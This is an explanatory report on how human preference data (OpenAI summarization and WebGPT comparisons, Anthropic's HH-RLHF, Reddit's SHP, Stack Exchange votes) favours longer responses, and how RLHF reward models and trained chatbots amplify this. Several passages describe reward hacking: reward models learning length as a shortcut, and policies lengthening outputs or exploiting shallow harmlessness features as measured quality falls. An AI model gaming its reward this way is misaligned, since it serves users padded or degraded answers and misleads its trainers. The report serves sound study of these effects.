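# The preference for longer responses in human preference datasets, and its effect on RLHF

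## What is a length preference, and how is it measured?

Chatbot developers ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, then train a language model to write more responses like the winners. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In many collections of these comparisons, the longer response wins more often than not, which is called a length preference. This preference matters because models are trained on the comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF in three settings, and in all three the model wrote longer responses after training than before.

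Nathan Lambert gives a reason for this in the chapter *Beyond “Just Style”* of his RLHF textbook: people who judge quickly may find a longer answer more thorough, helpful or trustworthy, and training fits the model to the average taste of many such people. That is plausible, but a response can also feel thorough because it is thorough. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how developers collect and use the comparisons.

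### From comparisons to a reward model

The basic unit of the data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a rater preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A rater here is anyone whose judgment determines the label, including paid contractors, crowdworkers, forum voters and chatbot users.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project, includes a pair of summaries that shows how hard the judgment can be. Both summarize a Reddit post by a bride who dreads shopping for her wedding dress. Summary A, at 26 words, mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B, at 14 words, mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate, since the bride never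 says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers selected this pair to illustrate the tension between accuracy and coverage, so it is not typical, but a majority label would count it as a win for the longer summary without recording the reason.

Labels lose other information too. Anthropic's early interface let raters show how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-step scale, but the developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*. "Chosen" also means only that a response was judged better than the alternative on the screen, so both responses may be wrong.

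A developer next fits a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that also serves to rate sports teams from their results:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / ( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) )

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of response A. The formula is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, a response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction,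 as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

Any feature that helps predict the winner will improve the reward model's fit, regardless of why raters chose that response. Suppose that longer responses win 60% of the pairs, and that a crude reward model can detect only which response is longer. The best fit then always scores the longer response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A real reward model reads the whole text and can use better predictors than length, but the labels don't show whether raters valued length itself or something that came with it.

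### From the reward model to a trained chatbot

RLHF starts from the SFT model, a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The goal is to

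maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the SFT model, y is a response that π writes, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved away from those of π₀, and β sets the price of moving. In practice the developer charges this price response by response, so that PPO works with the reward

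R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The KL penalty subtracts 2.3β from the reward for a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04 in their standard runs, which makes this penalty about 0.09 points of reward.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single type of response, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Neither reason concerns length, and length does not appear in the formula. The penalty may still slow the growth in response length, since much longer responses are usually improbable under the SFT model.

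Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed as a simpler alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or PPO. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the SFT model's. DPO therefore replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

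### Four measures

Researchers put numbers on the role of length in several ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

The simplest measure of length preference is the longer-wins rate, the share of preference pairs in which the longer response won. A rate of 50% means no length preference. Singhal and colleagues compute it as the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. On WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset in which human raters compared answers to open-ended questions, the rule is right 55.7% of the time. The rate doesn't account for the size of the length difference, so a difference of one token (a word or word fragment) counts as much as a difference of five hundred.

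Other papers report the gap in mean length, which is the average length of chosen responses minus the average length of rejected ones. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a gap of 16 characters, or just under 3 words. This measure reflects the size of the length difference in each pair, but a few extreme pairs can dominate it. Responses in that dataset are up to 10,991 characters long. If the chosen response were 10,000 characters longer than the rejected one in one pair per thousand, those pairs would add 10 characters to the gap.

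The correlation between reward and length describes the reward model, not the raters. It runs from −1 to +1, and a high value means that longer responses tend to get higher scores. Singhal and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, correlated length with score among those eight, and averaged the results over prompts. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) instead plots the scores of 4,000 SFT responses against their lengths, for a reward model trained on Anthropic's data, and finds a strong correlation. Measuring the correlation within each prompt is safer because the Bradley-Terry fit lets the overall level of scores differ between prompts. A plot that mixes prompts can therefore show or hide a correlation for reasons unrelated to how the reward model treats length.

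Finally, there is the length coefficient in a regression. Stiennon and colleagues predicted which of two summaries would win from two pieces of information: which models had written them, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In symbols,

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ · log( length of A / length of B )

where s(A) and s(B) stand for the strength of the two models and γ is the length coefficient. If γ is zero, length adds nothing to the prediction. If γ is 1, doubling the length of a summary doubles its odds of winning. Setting the last term to zero gives an estimate of how the two models would compare at equal length.

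A single coefficient for length averages over situations in which the preference may differ considerably. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) fitted a regression to people's ratings of chatbot responses and let the weight on length vary with prompt length and topic. The weight rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics.

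*Data Checklist* (2024) examined how much length explains preferences in SHP, a preference dataset from Stanford, and in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. In both, length alone provides some information about which response was preferred, but the full text provides more.

### How the measures can disagree

The gap in mean length and the longer-wins rate can point in opposite directions. Suppose that in 40 of 100 preference pairs the chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in the other 60 it is 50 tokens shorter. The gap in mean length is (40 × 200 − 60 × 50) / 100 = +50 tokens, which suggests a preference for long responses. But the longer-wins rate, the share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen, is only 40%. If every rater had made the opposite choice, the gap would be −50 tokens and the rate 60%.

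In a regression on these same pairs, the sign of the length coefficient depends on how length is coded. If the analyst records only which response is longer, the coefficient is about −0.41. If the analyst uses the difference in tokens, it is roughly 0.0064 per token, because the length differences are much larger in the 40 pairs where the longer response won than in the 60 where it lost. A reward model built on the second coefficient would score the longer response higher in all 100 pairs, although raters preferred the shorter one in 60. Its scores would correlate perfectly with length, so PPO could raise any response's score by lengthening it. No actual reward model is this crude, but the example shows why a figure from one measure can't be substituted for a figure from another.

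The measures diverge in real data as well. Singhal and colleagues report two of them for three datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer-wins rate | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Synthetic: prompts that ask for better or worse responses | 63.1% | 0.67 |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest length preference in its labels, but the reward model trained on it has the strongest correlation with length. A mild imbalance in the data therefore does not guarantee a mild effect in the reward model.

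### Length preference and length bias

Length preference is the observed tendency of longer responses to win, whatever the cause. Length bias is the part of that preference that remains when the responses' content is equally good. For example, raters might rightly choose a longer recipe because it gives the oven temperature and the shorter one doesn't. They might also choose a recipe that is longer only because it repeats each step in different words. Both choices count equally towards the longer-wins rate, but only the second is evidence of length bias.

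Most published figures measure only the preference, even when they are reported as a bias. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of responses to clinical cases, finds that winning responses are systematically longer than losing ones and calls this "verbosity bias". *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) treats longer chosen responses as a sign of length bias in human labelling, but warns that explaining human preference by length alone is an oversimplification. Singhal and colleagues count it as length bias whenever the longer response wins more than 50% of the time, but grant that length may be legitimate to optimize because longer responses can be more informative. A difference in length between winners and losers cannot establish a bias unless the longer winners are also shown to be no better.

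One way to measure a length preference is to choose a task where quality is easy to check. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wordy correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. The test can detect a bias in either direction, and several recent reward models penalized wordiness. However, the design covers only tasks with a verifiable answer, and it equates quality with correctness.

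Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tried to separate length from quality in ordinary text. The naive method takes the average reward of long responses and subtracts the average reward of short ones, which mixes the effect of length with that of everything else that differs between the two groups. What they wanted was a causal effect:

average effect of length = E[ R(x, y long) − R(x, y short) ]

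where the two versions of y differ in length and in nothing else. Such twins do not exist in the data, so a language model has to write them. It also tends to change other things on the way, such as fixing typos. The authors therefore had it rewrite each response to the opposite length and then rewrite the result back, and compared the two rewrites with each other, so that incidental changes would appear on both sides and cancel. The effect of length came out much smaller than the naive method suggested, and they concluded that the reported length bias of reward models "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. Their result concerns reward models and not human raters, and it depends on the rewriter's ability to change length while leaving the substance alone, which the authors admit is a matter of judgment.

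"Equal quality" is hard to define. Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor in judging summaries, but add that the right length is implicitly part of the task, since it depends on how much coverage a reader would give up for brevity. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing length bias, leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Explanations with supporting evidence tend to earn higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and users sometimes ask for a long and detailed response, so a reward model with no correlation between score and length would fail those users.

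## Did the raters hired by OpenAI and Anthropic prefer longer responses?

The raters preferred longer responses by a modest margin. In the comparisons that OpenAI collected for its summarization and WebGPT projects, raters chose the longer response between 54% and 62% of the time. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, chosen responses are about 12% longer on average than rejected ones. Reward models trained on such comparisons sometimes favoured longer responses more strongly than the raters did.

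### The summarization raters and their instructions

Stiennon and colleagues hired contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and paid them by the hour. New contractors practised on a shared set of examples, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point confidence scale.

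The raters had to think about what each summary said. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Lambert's explanation for the length preference, that people who judge quickly may mistake a long answer for a thorough one, fits these conditions poorly.

The instructions suggest another explanation. They listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, with conciseness fifth: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness, and matching its style. The researchers' overall standard was how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. By that standard, a relevant extra detail is likely to help a summary more than a few unnecessary words hurt it.

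For example, when raters scored several summaries of one post from 1 to 7, they marked summaries down for leaving things out but did not give good scores for length alone. The post's writer had forgotten to give one of her two bosses her schedule from the other job. An 11-word summary, which included only that she had made a mistake and didn't know what to do, scored 7 for accuracy but 3 for coverage and 2 overall. The longest summary, at 51 words, was the post's opening sentences copied word for word, and it scored 3 overall. The writer's own 32-word summary scored 6.

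The project also kept its summaries short. Its references were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and the researchers kept only posts whose reference was 24 to 48 tokens long. They wanted to limit the effect of length on quality and to compare the references with the trained models' summaries at equal length, which required the two to overlap in length. Summaries under 16 tokens were also usually poor. This length limit, together with filters for profanity and for updates to earlier posts, cut the collection from 287,790 posts to 123,169.

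A later check supported the restriction, as the reward model scored the excluded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.5-point gap divides the odds of being preferred by about 1.6. However, the check is partly circular, because the project's reward models favoured longer summaries and the filter had removed some summaries for being short.

### How often the longer summary won

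The supplement to the paper reports how often various simple rules agreed with the raters. One of the rules picks the longer summary, so its agreement rate is the longer-wins rate. The same tables show how often the reward model picked the longer summary:

| Source of both summaries | Raters chose the longer | Reward model (6.7B) chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model, Reddit posts | 54.4% | 54.3% |
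| 6.7B SFT model, Reddit posts | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| 6.7B RLHF model, Reddit posts | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| 6.7B SFT model, news articles | 62.4% | 64.7% |

1.3B and 6.7B are models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The standard errors range from 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Both summaries in a pair come from the same model with the same sampling settings, so the rates can't be due to a stronger model also writing longer summaries.

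On Reddit posts, the raters had a small but measurable preference for longer summaries. The researchers who trained them may have shared it. On summaries from the 1.3B SFT model, the researchers chose the longer one 55.5% of the time, but the standard error was 4.3 points, so they may have had no preference. These results don't suggest that the raters valued length more than the researchers did.

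The rate was higher for news articles, where the 48-token limit did not apply. These summaries also varied more in length. Summaries from the 6.7B model trained on news summaries had a standard deviation in length of 103 characters, compared with about 30 for the Reddit-trained SFT models when they summarized news. Summaries that differ more in length can also differ more in how much they cover, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that raters cared more about length itself.

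### How much of the trained model's advantage came from length?

After RLHF, the summarization models wrote summaries near the maximum permitted length. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to the raters' preference for longer summaries within the limit. Writing close to a 48-token limit is reasonable, because a 30-token summary has room for another detail and a few more words take little time to read.

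A young man about to go on his first date summarized his own post in 21 words. The SFT model's summary has 25 words and the RLHF model's has 28. Only the RLHF model's summary mentions that the date is tomorrow and that he will cycle to the beach. It also ends by thanking the reader, which adds length but no information.

Raters preferred the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time. Using the regression described earlier, the researchers estimated that this figure would be about 65% if the summaries were of equal length. Length thus accounted for about a quarter of the model's 20-point lead over 50%.

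The drop from 70% to 65% also gives a rough lower limit for the effect of length on the raters. The odds of winning fell from 2.33 to 1.86, so length had multiplied them by about 1.26. The references had at least 24 tokens and the task set a maximum of 48, so the model's summaries could be at most about twice as long as the references. If they had all been twice as long, doubling the length would multiply the odds by 1.26. The actual difference in length was presumably smaller, so doubling the length would have had a larger effect.

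Most of the advantage remained after controlling for length. The 1.3B RLHF model won 61% of comparisons with the references before the control, so a drop of about five points still leaves it ahead. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B RLHF model and the SFT model of the same size. The researchers also plotted quality against summary length, and the 6.7B RLHF model scored higher than both the SFT model and the references at all lengths. That comparison doesn't depend on the regression's assumption that each doubling of length has the same effect on the odds.

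The five points are not an estimate of length bias, because the regression attributes to length the effect of everything that tends to come with it, including the facts in the extra words. Some of the five points probably came from better coverage. When raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, the RLHF models beat the SFT models on all four, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7B RLHF model received the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the references.

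A comparison on news articles shows how misleading a length control can be. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article, which averaged 475 characters, an average score of 6.23 out of 7. They gave the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, 5.54. According to a linear regression, the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at 314 characters, so length seems to explain 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap.

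The researchers then read a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, raters had scored the three sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article, often because they were written for readers who could see the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. Excluding these 20 cases would have raised the references' score by about 0.5 points relative to the three sentences. That calculation is one-sided because it keeps seven cases in which raters preferred the reference by a similar margin. Even so, content explained much of a difference that the regression attributed to length, and the researchers found the raters' decisions reasonable overall.

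In the news data, extra length also seems to have mattered more when summaries were short. The Reddit-trained 6.7B RLHF model's news summaries averaged 175 characters, and 100 additional characters went with a 0.87-point increase in quality. The reference summaries averaged 314 characters, and the same addition went with an increase of only 0.14 points. The pattern is uneven across the other models, but a general preference for long text would not predict such a difference.

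### Did the reward model exaggerate the raters' preference?

In three of the four rows of the table above, the reward model chose the longer summary more often than the raters did. This alone doesn't show that it learned the raters' preferences incorrectly. Raters are inconsistent (they agreed with each other on only about 72% of the training comparisons), whereas a reward model always gives the same pair the same scores. If raters had a 57% chance of choosing the longer summary in every pair, a reward model that learned this perfectly would score the longer summary slightly higher each time, and so choose it in 100% of the pairs.

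Stiennon and colleagues ran a more direct test. They asked raters to edit summaries to improve them, and other raters then compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. The reward models scored the same pairs:

| Effect of the edit | Raters preferred the edit | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
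| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

The reward models recognized improvements that added words about as well as the raters did, but were at least ten percentage points worse at recognizing improvements that removed words. The paper's main text reports a slightly larger shortfall for the 6.7B model, 62.6% against the raters' 76.4%. Raters also preferred the lengthening edits more often than the shortening ones, but the lengthening edits may have been better. Judging from the overall averages, about three quarters of the edits meant to improve a summary made it longer.

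Another test held the content fixed by comparing a post's title, used as its summary, with the same title repeated twice. The 6.7B reward model preferred the repeated title 41.6% of the time, and the 1.3B model 15.4%. The repetition adds no information, so these choices are hard to explain as a preference for coverage. The paper reports no such test with raters.

When the researchers optimized a model much harder against an earlier reward model, its summaries became long and poor. Raters' preference for them fell, even as the reward model predicted that it would rise.

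### WebGPT: a similar preference in much longer answers

WebGPT, OpenAI's project on answering questions using a web browser, produced a public dataset of about 19,600 comparisons. The questions call for explanations, such as why adults don't roll out of bed, and the answers average 169 tokens, more than three times the maximum length of the Reddit summaries.

Singhal and colleagues report that the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, or roughly 10,900 wins to 8,700. With so many pairs, the standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points if the comparisons are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the rate is close to the 54% to 57% for Reddit summaries, even though the answers were far longer than the summaries. Unlike the summarization figures, it is not controlled for quality and may include pairs in which a better model wrote the longer answer.

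A standard reward model trained on the WebGPT labels predicted which answer the rater preferred in 61.5% of held-out pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and always picking the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time, so length alone gives about half of the reward model's improvement over guessing. But longer answers may also win for other reasons that the model detected, so these figures don't show how many of its correct predictions were based on length.

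Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for five passes over the data. For each pair, they recorded how much higher it scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, averaged over every pass except the first. For most pairs the difference was near zero, which suggests that the model learned little from them. When the model scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether it was the chosen answer or the rejected one.

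This helps explain how labels with a mild length preference can produce a reward model whose scores correlate strongly with length. Length may be one of the few patterns the model can easily learn from difficult comparisons, in which case a minority of easy pairs has a disproportionate influence. The confident mistakes also show that the model had trouble learning why raters chose the shorter answer in about 44% of the pairs. Although the raters never directly asked for longer answers, PPO training against this reward model then more than doubled the average answer length.

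### Anthropic's HH-RLHF

For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers talked with a language model and chose between two of its responses. In the helpful part of the dataset, they asked for help with ordinary tasks, and in the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses.

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported average lengths for 115,396 pairs from this dataset, after removing noisy samples. Chosen responses averaged 82.2 tokens and rejected ones 73.6, so chosen responses were about 12% longer. The prompts, which include the earlier conversation, are counted separately and average 160.4 tokens.

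The gap of 8.6 tokens is roughly 34 characters, at about four characters per token of English text. That is about twice the 16 characters reported in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. Filtering may account for some of the difference. The two analyses may also include the helpful and harmless parts in different proportions, as Dong and colleagues do not say whether their pairs come from both. Chosen responses are longer on average in both analyses, but the size of the gap depends on how the analyst prepares the data.

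The gap also doesn't determine how often the longer response won. If the two responses in a pair always differed by 40 tokens, a gap of 8.6 tokens would mean that the longer one won about 61% of the time. If they always differed by 80 tokens, the rate would be about 55%. Real differences vary from pair to pair, so the rate could also lie outside this range. The gap therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred longer responses more strongly than OpenAI's contractors did.

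The strong correlation between score and length in *Loose lips sink ships* comes from a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. The paper treats length as a confounding factor, on the grounds that raters tend to favour longer text and the reward model learns length as a shortcut from their labels. It assumes that raters have this tendency and does not measure it. It also argues that the correlation contradicts human intent, because length alone should not determine whether a response is helpful or harmless. But a correlation between length and score doesn't mean that length alone determines the score, and helpful responses may well be longer on average.

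The paper's opening example shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. A user asks for the saying "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. The SFT model answers in 23 words about a brother who never puts off repairs. After PPO with the standard reward model, the answer has 35 words and describes someone who fixes small problems with a car before they grow. The paper presents this as a decline, and the longer answer does use two sentences where the user asked for one. But it also illustrates the saying more fully, and some raters might reasonably prefer it.

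Other reward models trained partly on HH-RLHF show a weaker relationship. Dong and colleagues trained one on ten preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and found an average correlation of only 0.06 between score and length among responses to the same prompt. HH-RLHF supplied about 14% of the pairs, and in several of the other datasets the chosen responses are shorter than the rejected ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's raters, but it shows that training on their labels need not produce a strong correlation when other training data favor shorter responses.

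### The harmless part behaves differently

When crowdworkers try to provoke a harmful response, the best reply may be a short refusal. A longer reply gives the model more opportunities to say something harmful. The preference for longer responses may therefore be weaker in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, or even reversed.

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data alone, and it tended to score shorter responses higher. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO training with this reward model did not make responses longer. The outputs eventually began to look strange, and the researchers take this as a sign that harmlessness has its own shallow features that a model can exploit.

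These results describe a reward model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly only 68% of the time, so they don't establish how often the crowdworkers chose the shorter response. But they make it unlikely that training on human preferences rewards length regardless of what the raters are asked to judge. They also suggest that the positive correlation in *Loose lips sink ships*, whose reward model was trained on both parts of the dataset, came mainly from the helpful part. However, the two papers used different models and measured the correlation differently.

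People also preferred slightly shorter responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from outside Anthropic in which they judged both helpfulness and safety. In the 26,874 pairs that Dong and colleagues used, chosen responses averaged 70.4 tokens and rejected ones 74.6. This small difference can't be attributed to safety alone, because the labels combine both kinds of judgment. But it is the reverse of the gap in HH-RLHF, where chosen responses were longer, and it comes from human labels rather than a reward model.

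## Do votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange favour longer answers?

Votes on both sites favour longer answers. In one filtered set of Reddit comparisons, the preferred comment is on average almost twice as long as the other. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time. People wrote the answers on both sites, so the writing habits of chatbots can't explain the pattern. Unlike hired raters, forum voters have no instructions, aren't asked to compare two particular answers, and can see how other people have voted.

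### How SHP turns votes into labels

The Reddit comparisons come from Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, which contains about 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic-specific forums. The prompt is a post that asks a question or gives an instruction, and the two responses are comments that reply directly to it. The topics range from baking to legal advice, but the engineering, cooking and baking forums supply 42% of the pairs, while the history forum supplies less than 1%.

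A comment's score on Reddit is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so they tend to score higher whatever their merit. The developers therefore treated the higher-scoring comment in a pair as preferred only if it was also the later one, and discarded the other pairs.

For example, suppose a comment posted at 9 a.m. has a score of 20 and one posted at noon has a score of 45. The noon comment scored higher despite less exposure, so voters probably preferred it. If the scores were reversed, the 9 a.m. comment's lead might come from its three extra hours of exposure, and SHP would not include the pair.

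Published descriptions of this rule conflict. The list of selection criteria in the dataset's documentation requires the preferred comment to have been posted before the other or at the same time, and *Data Checklist* repeats this. That rule would keep exactly the pairs in which extra exposure could explain the preferred comment's higher score. But the documentation's introduction describes the preferred comment as the later one, as does its definition of the field that records the time between the two comments. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses four of the subreddits, does too. The list of criteria probably contains a mistake.

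The developers also required a score of at least 10 for the post and at least 2 for each comment. Even the rejected comment in each pair therefore had at least one upvote.

### What the time rule doesn't correct

The rule removes the advantage of early comments, but voters still influence each other. Comment scores are public, and a high score attracts further upvotes, which Stanford NLP calls a herding effect. If the first few readers slightly favour a longer comment, later readers may follow them and greatly widen its lead. Voters might have ranked the comments differently if the scores had been hidden.

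The rule could also create a length difference even if voters ignored length. Detailed answers take longer to write, so long comments may appear later. As an extreme case, suppose that every pair consists of a short early comment and a long late one, and that each is equally likely to get the higher score. The rule would discard the half of the pairs in which the early comment won, and the longer comment would win in all the rest.

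The real effect must be much weaker, and it could even be reversed if later commenters mostly add brief remarks. The pairs that SHP leaves out, in which the earlier comment scored higher, would help settle this. If the longer comment usually scored higher in those pairs too, timing could not be the main explanation.

### How much longer are the preferred comments?

Dong and colleagues report that, across 93,301 pairs from SHP, the chosen comments average 173.6 tokens and the rejected ones 88.8. The gap of 84.8 tokens is almost ten times the gap they found in HH-RLHF.

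However, they had filtered the pairs before calculating these averages. They kept only pairs in which the preferred comment's score was more than twice the other's, and at most five pairs per post, which left about a quarter of SHP. SHP's developers used almost the same filter to train their own preference model, described in Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, because fewer, clearer preferences gave better results than the full set. The averages therefore describe the kind of data that developers train on, but not Reddit votes in general.

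The score filter would widen the length gap if longer comments tend to win by larger margins. That is plausible, but the published averages cover only the pairs that passed the filter. If chosen and rejected comments were equally long in the pairs it removed, the gap across the whole dataset would be about 20 tokens, still more than twice the gap in HH-RLHF. It would be smaller than that only if rejected comments were longer on average in the removed pairs.

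The limit of five pairs per post may instead make the gap smaller. SHP takes up to 50 comments from a post, and one popular comment can beat many of the others. If that comment is long, its length counts once for every pair it wins, and the limit reduces this repetition. A few very long comments could also account for part of the gap, since entries in SHP can be as long as about 10,100 tokens.

### How well does length predict the votes?

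*Data Checklist*, whose authors include three of SHP's four creators, measures how much length helps a model to predict the preferred response. The measure is called usable information:

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the label, X is the information the model receives, and H is the model's uncertainty about the label, in bits. The researchers trained T5-base, a small language model, to predict the label with and without X. They compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the correct label on pairs not used in training. If the labels are evenly split, a model without any input has 1 bit of uncertainty, so an X that allowed perfect prediction would provide 1 bit of information.

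Most preferences are hard to predict, so the values are much lower in practice. Suppose that the longer response wins 65% of the time, and that a model always gives it a 65% chance. The usable information is then

0.65 · log₂(0.65 / 0.5) + 0.35 · log₂(0.35 / 0.5) ≈ 0.066 bits

This happens to be the value that the researchers found for length on SHP. They measured length as the difference in word count between the two responses, and treated anything above 0.01 bits as meaningful:

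| Information given to the model | SHP | HH-RLHF, helpful part |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.117 | – |
| Length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Full text, in addition to the length difference | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Text with both responses made equally long | 0.031 | – |
| Full text, in addition to the equal-length text | 0.073 | – |

In both datasets, length helps predict which response wins, but the text adds further information. The 0.037 bits for HH-RLHF are equivalent to predicting the winner correctly about 61% of the time. The longer response may have won less often than the 65% and 61% figures suggest, because the model also used the size of the length difference, and length predicted the winner more reliably when that difference was large.

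When the model received both the length difference and the text, it had 0.135 bits of usable information on SHP and 0.116 on HH-RLHF. Length alone thus provided about half of that information on SHP and about a third on HH-RLHF. The paper concludes that the length pattern is more common in web data than in crowdsourced data.

This doesn't mean that Reddit voters care more about length than Anthropic's crowdworkers do. For another experiment, the researchers removed SHP pairs in which one comment was at least twice as long as the other, which eliminated 89,000 of 199,000 pairs. Length can better predict the winner when the differences are this large. If differences in HH-RLHF are usually smaller, the same preference for length would produce less usable information there.

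The same experiment suggests that the pairs with very unequal lengths contributed little else. A model trained with DPO on the remaining 110,000 pairs was only 0.11% less accurate at predicting preferences in unfiltered test data, but its average response was 57 words long instead of 109.

The test with equally long responses is harder to interpret. The researchers repeated the shorter response until it was as long as the other one. Usable information fell from 0.117 to 0.031 bits, which seems to suggest that length provides most of it, but the 0.031 bits are not a reliable estimate of what content contributes. The estimate could be too low, because repetition makes a response look odd and may have made its content harder for the model to use. It could also be too high, because a model could learn to recognize repeated text and infer which response had been shorter.

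### Upvotes on Stack Exchange

Singhal and colleagues analysed 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, which they also used for PPO training. The answers average 236 tokens, and each pair is labelled by which answer received more upvotes. The longer answer received more in 59.6% of pairs. With this many pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if some answers appear in several pairs.

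A reward model trained on these votes predicted the winner 70% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would achieve about half of the model's improvement over guessing. Length accounts for a similar share of the usable information in SHP, although the two calculations measure different things.

Singhal and colleagues describe the Stack Exchange labels as based on upvotes, with no condition on which answer came first, so early answers keep any advantage from longer exposure. If detailed answers take longer to write and appear later, this advantage should help short answers on Stack Exchange, whereas SHP's rule would favour long ones on Reddit. Longer answers won on both sites, so a tendency for long answers to arrive late can't explain both results, though it may have enlarged the gap on Reddit.

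### Why might longer forum answers win?

The simplest explanation is that longer answers are more useful. But short forum comments can also be jokes, guesses or questions for the poster, and these compete with full answers for votes. In most comparisons of chatbot responses, both texts at least try to answer the prompt. Some of the gap on Reddit may therefore reflect the weakness of very short comments rather than the appeal of long ones.

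*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports the idea that information matters more than length. In its experiment, GPT-4 acted as the judge and preferred detailed responses to ordinary ones, but it preferred an ordinary response to the same response pasted three times. Forum voters may judge differently, but they also have little reason to upvote a repetitive comment.

Expertise could also explain why longer answers get more votes. People who know a subject well have more to say about it, and voters may be rewarding their knowledge. A forum's rules can strengthen the link between expertise and length. For example, moderators of the history subreddit expect answers to cite sources, which usually makes them longer.

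One test in *Data Checklist* bears on this explanation. It measured how rare the words in each comment were, which provided only 0.006 bits of usable information across SHP, below the paper's threshold. Word rarity was more useful in some specialized forums, including those on science and cars. But it is a poor measure of expertise, since experts often explain things in plain words. The result only makes it unlikely that voters generally reward technical language.

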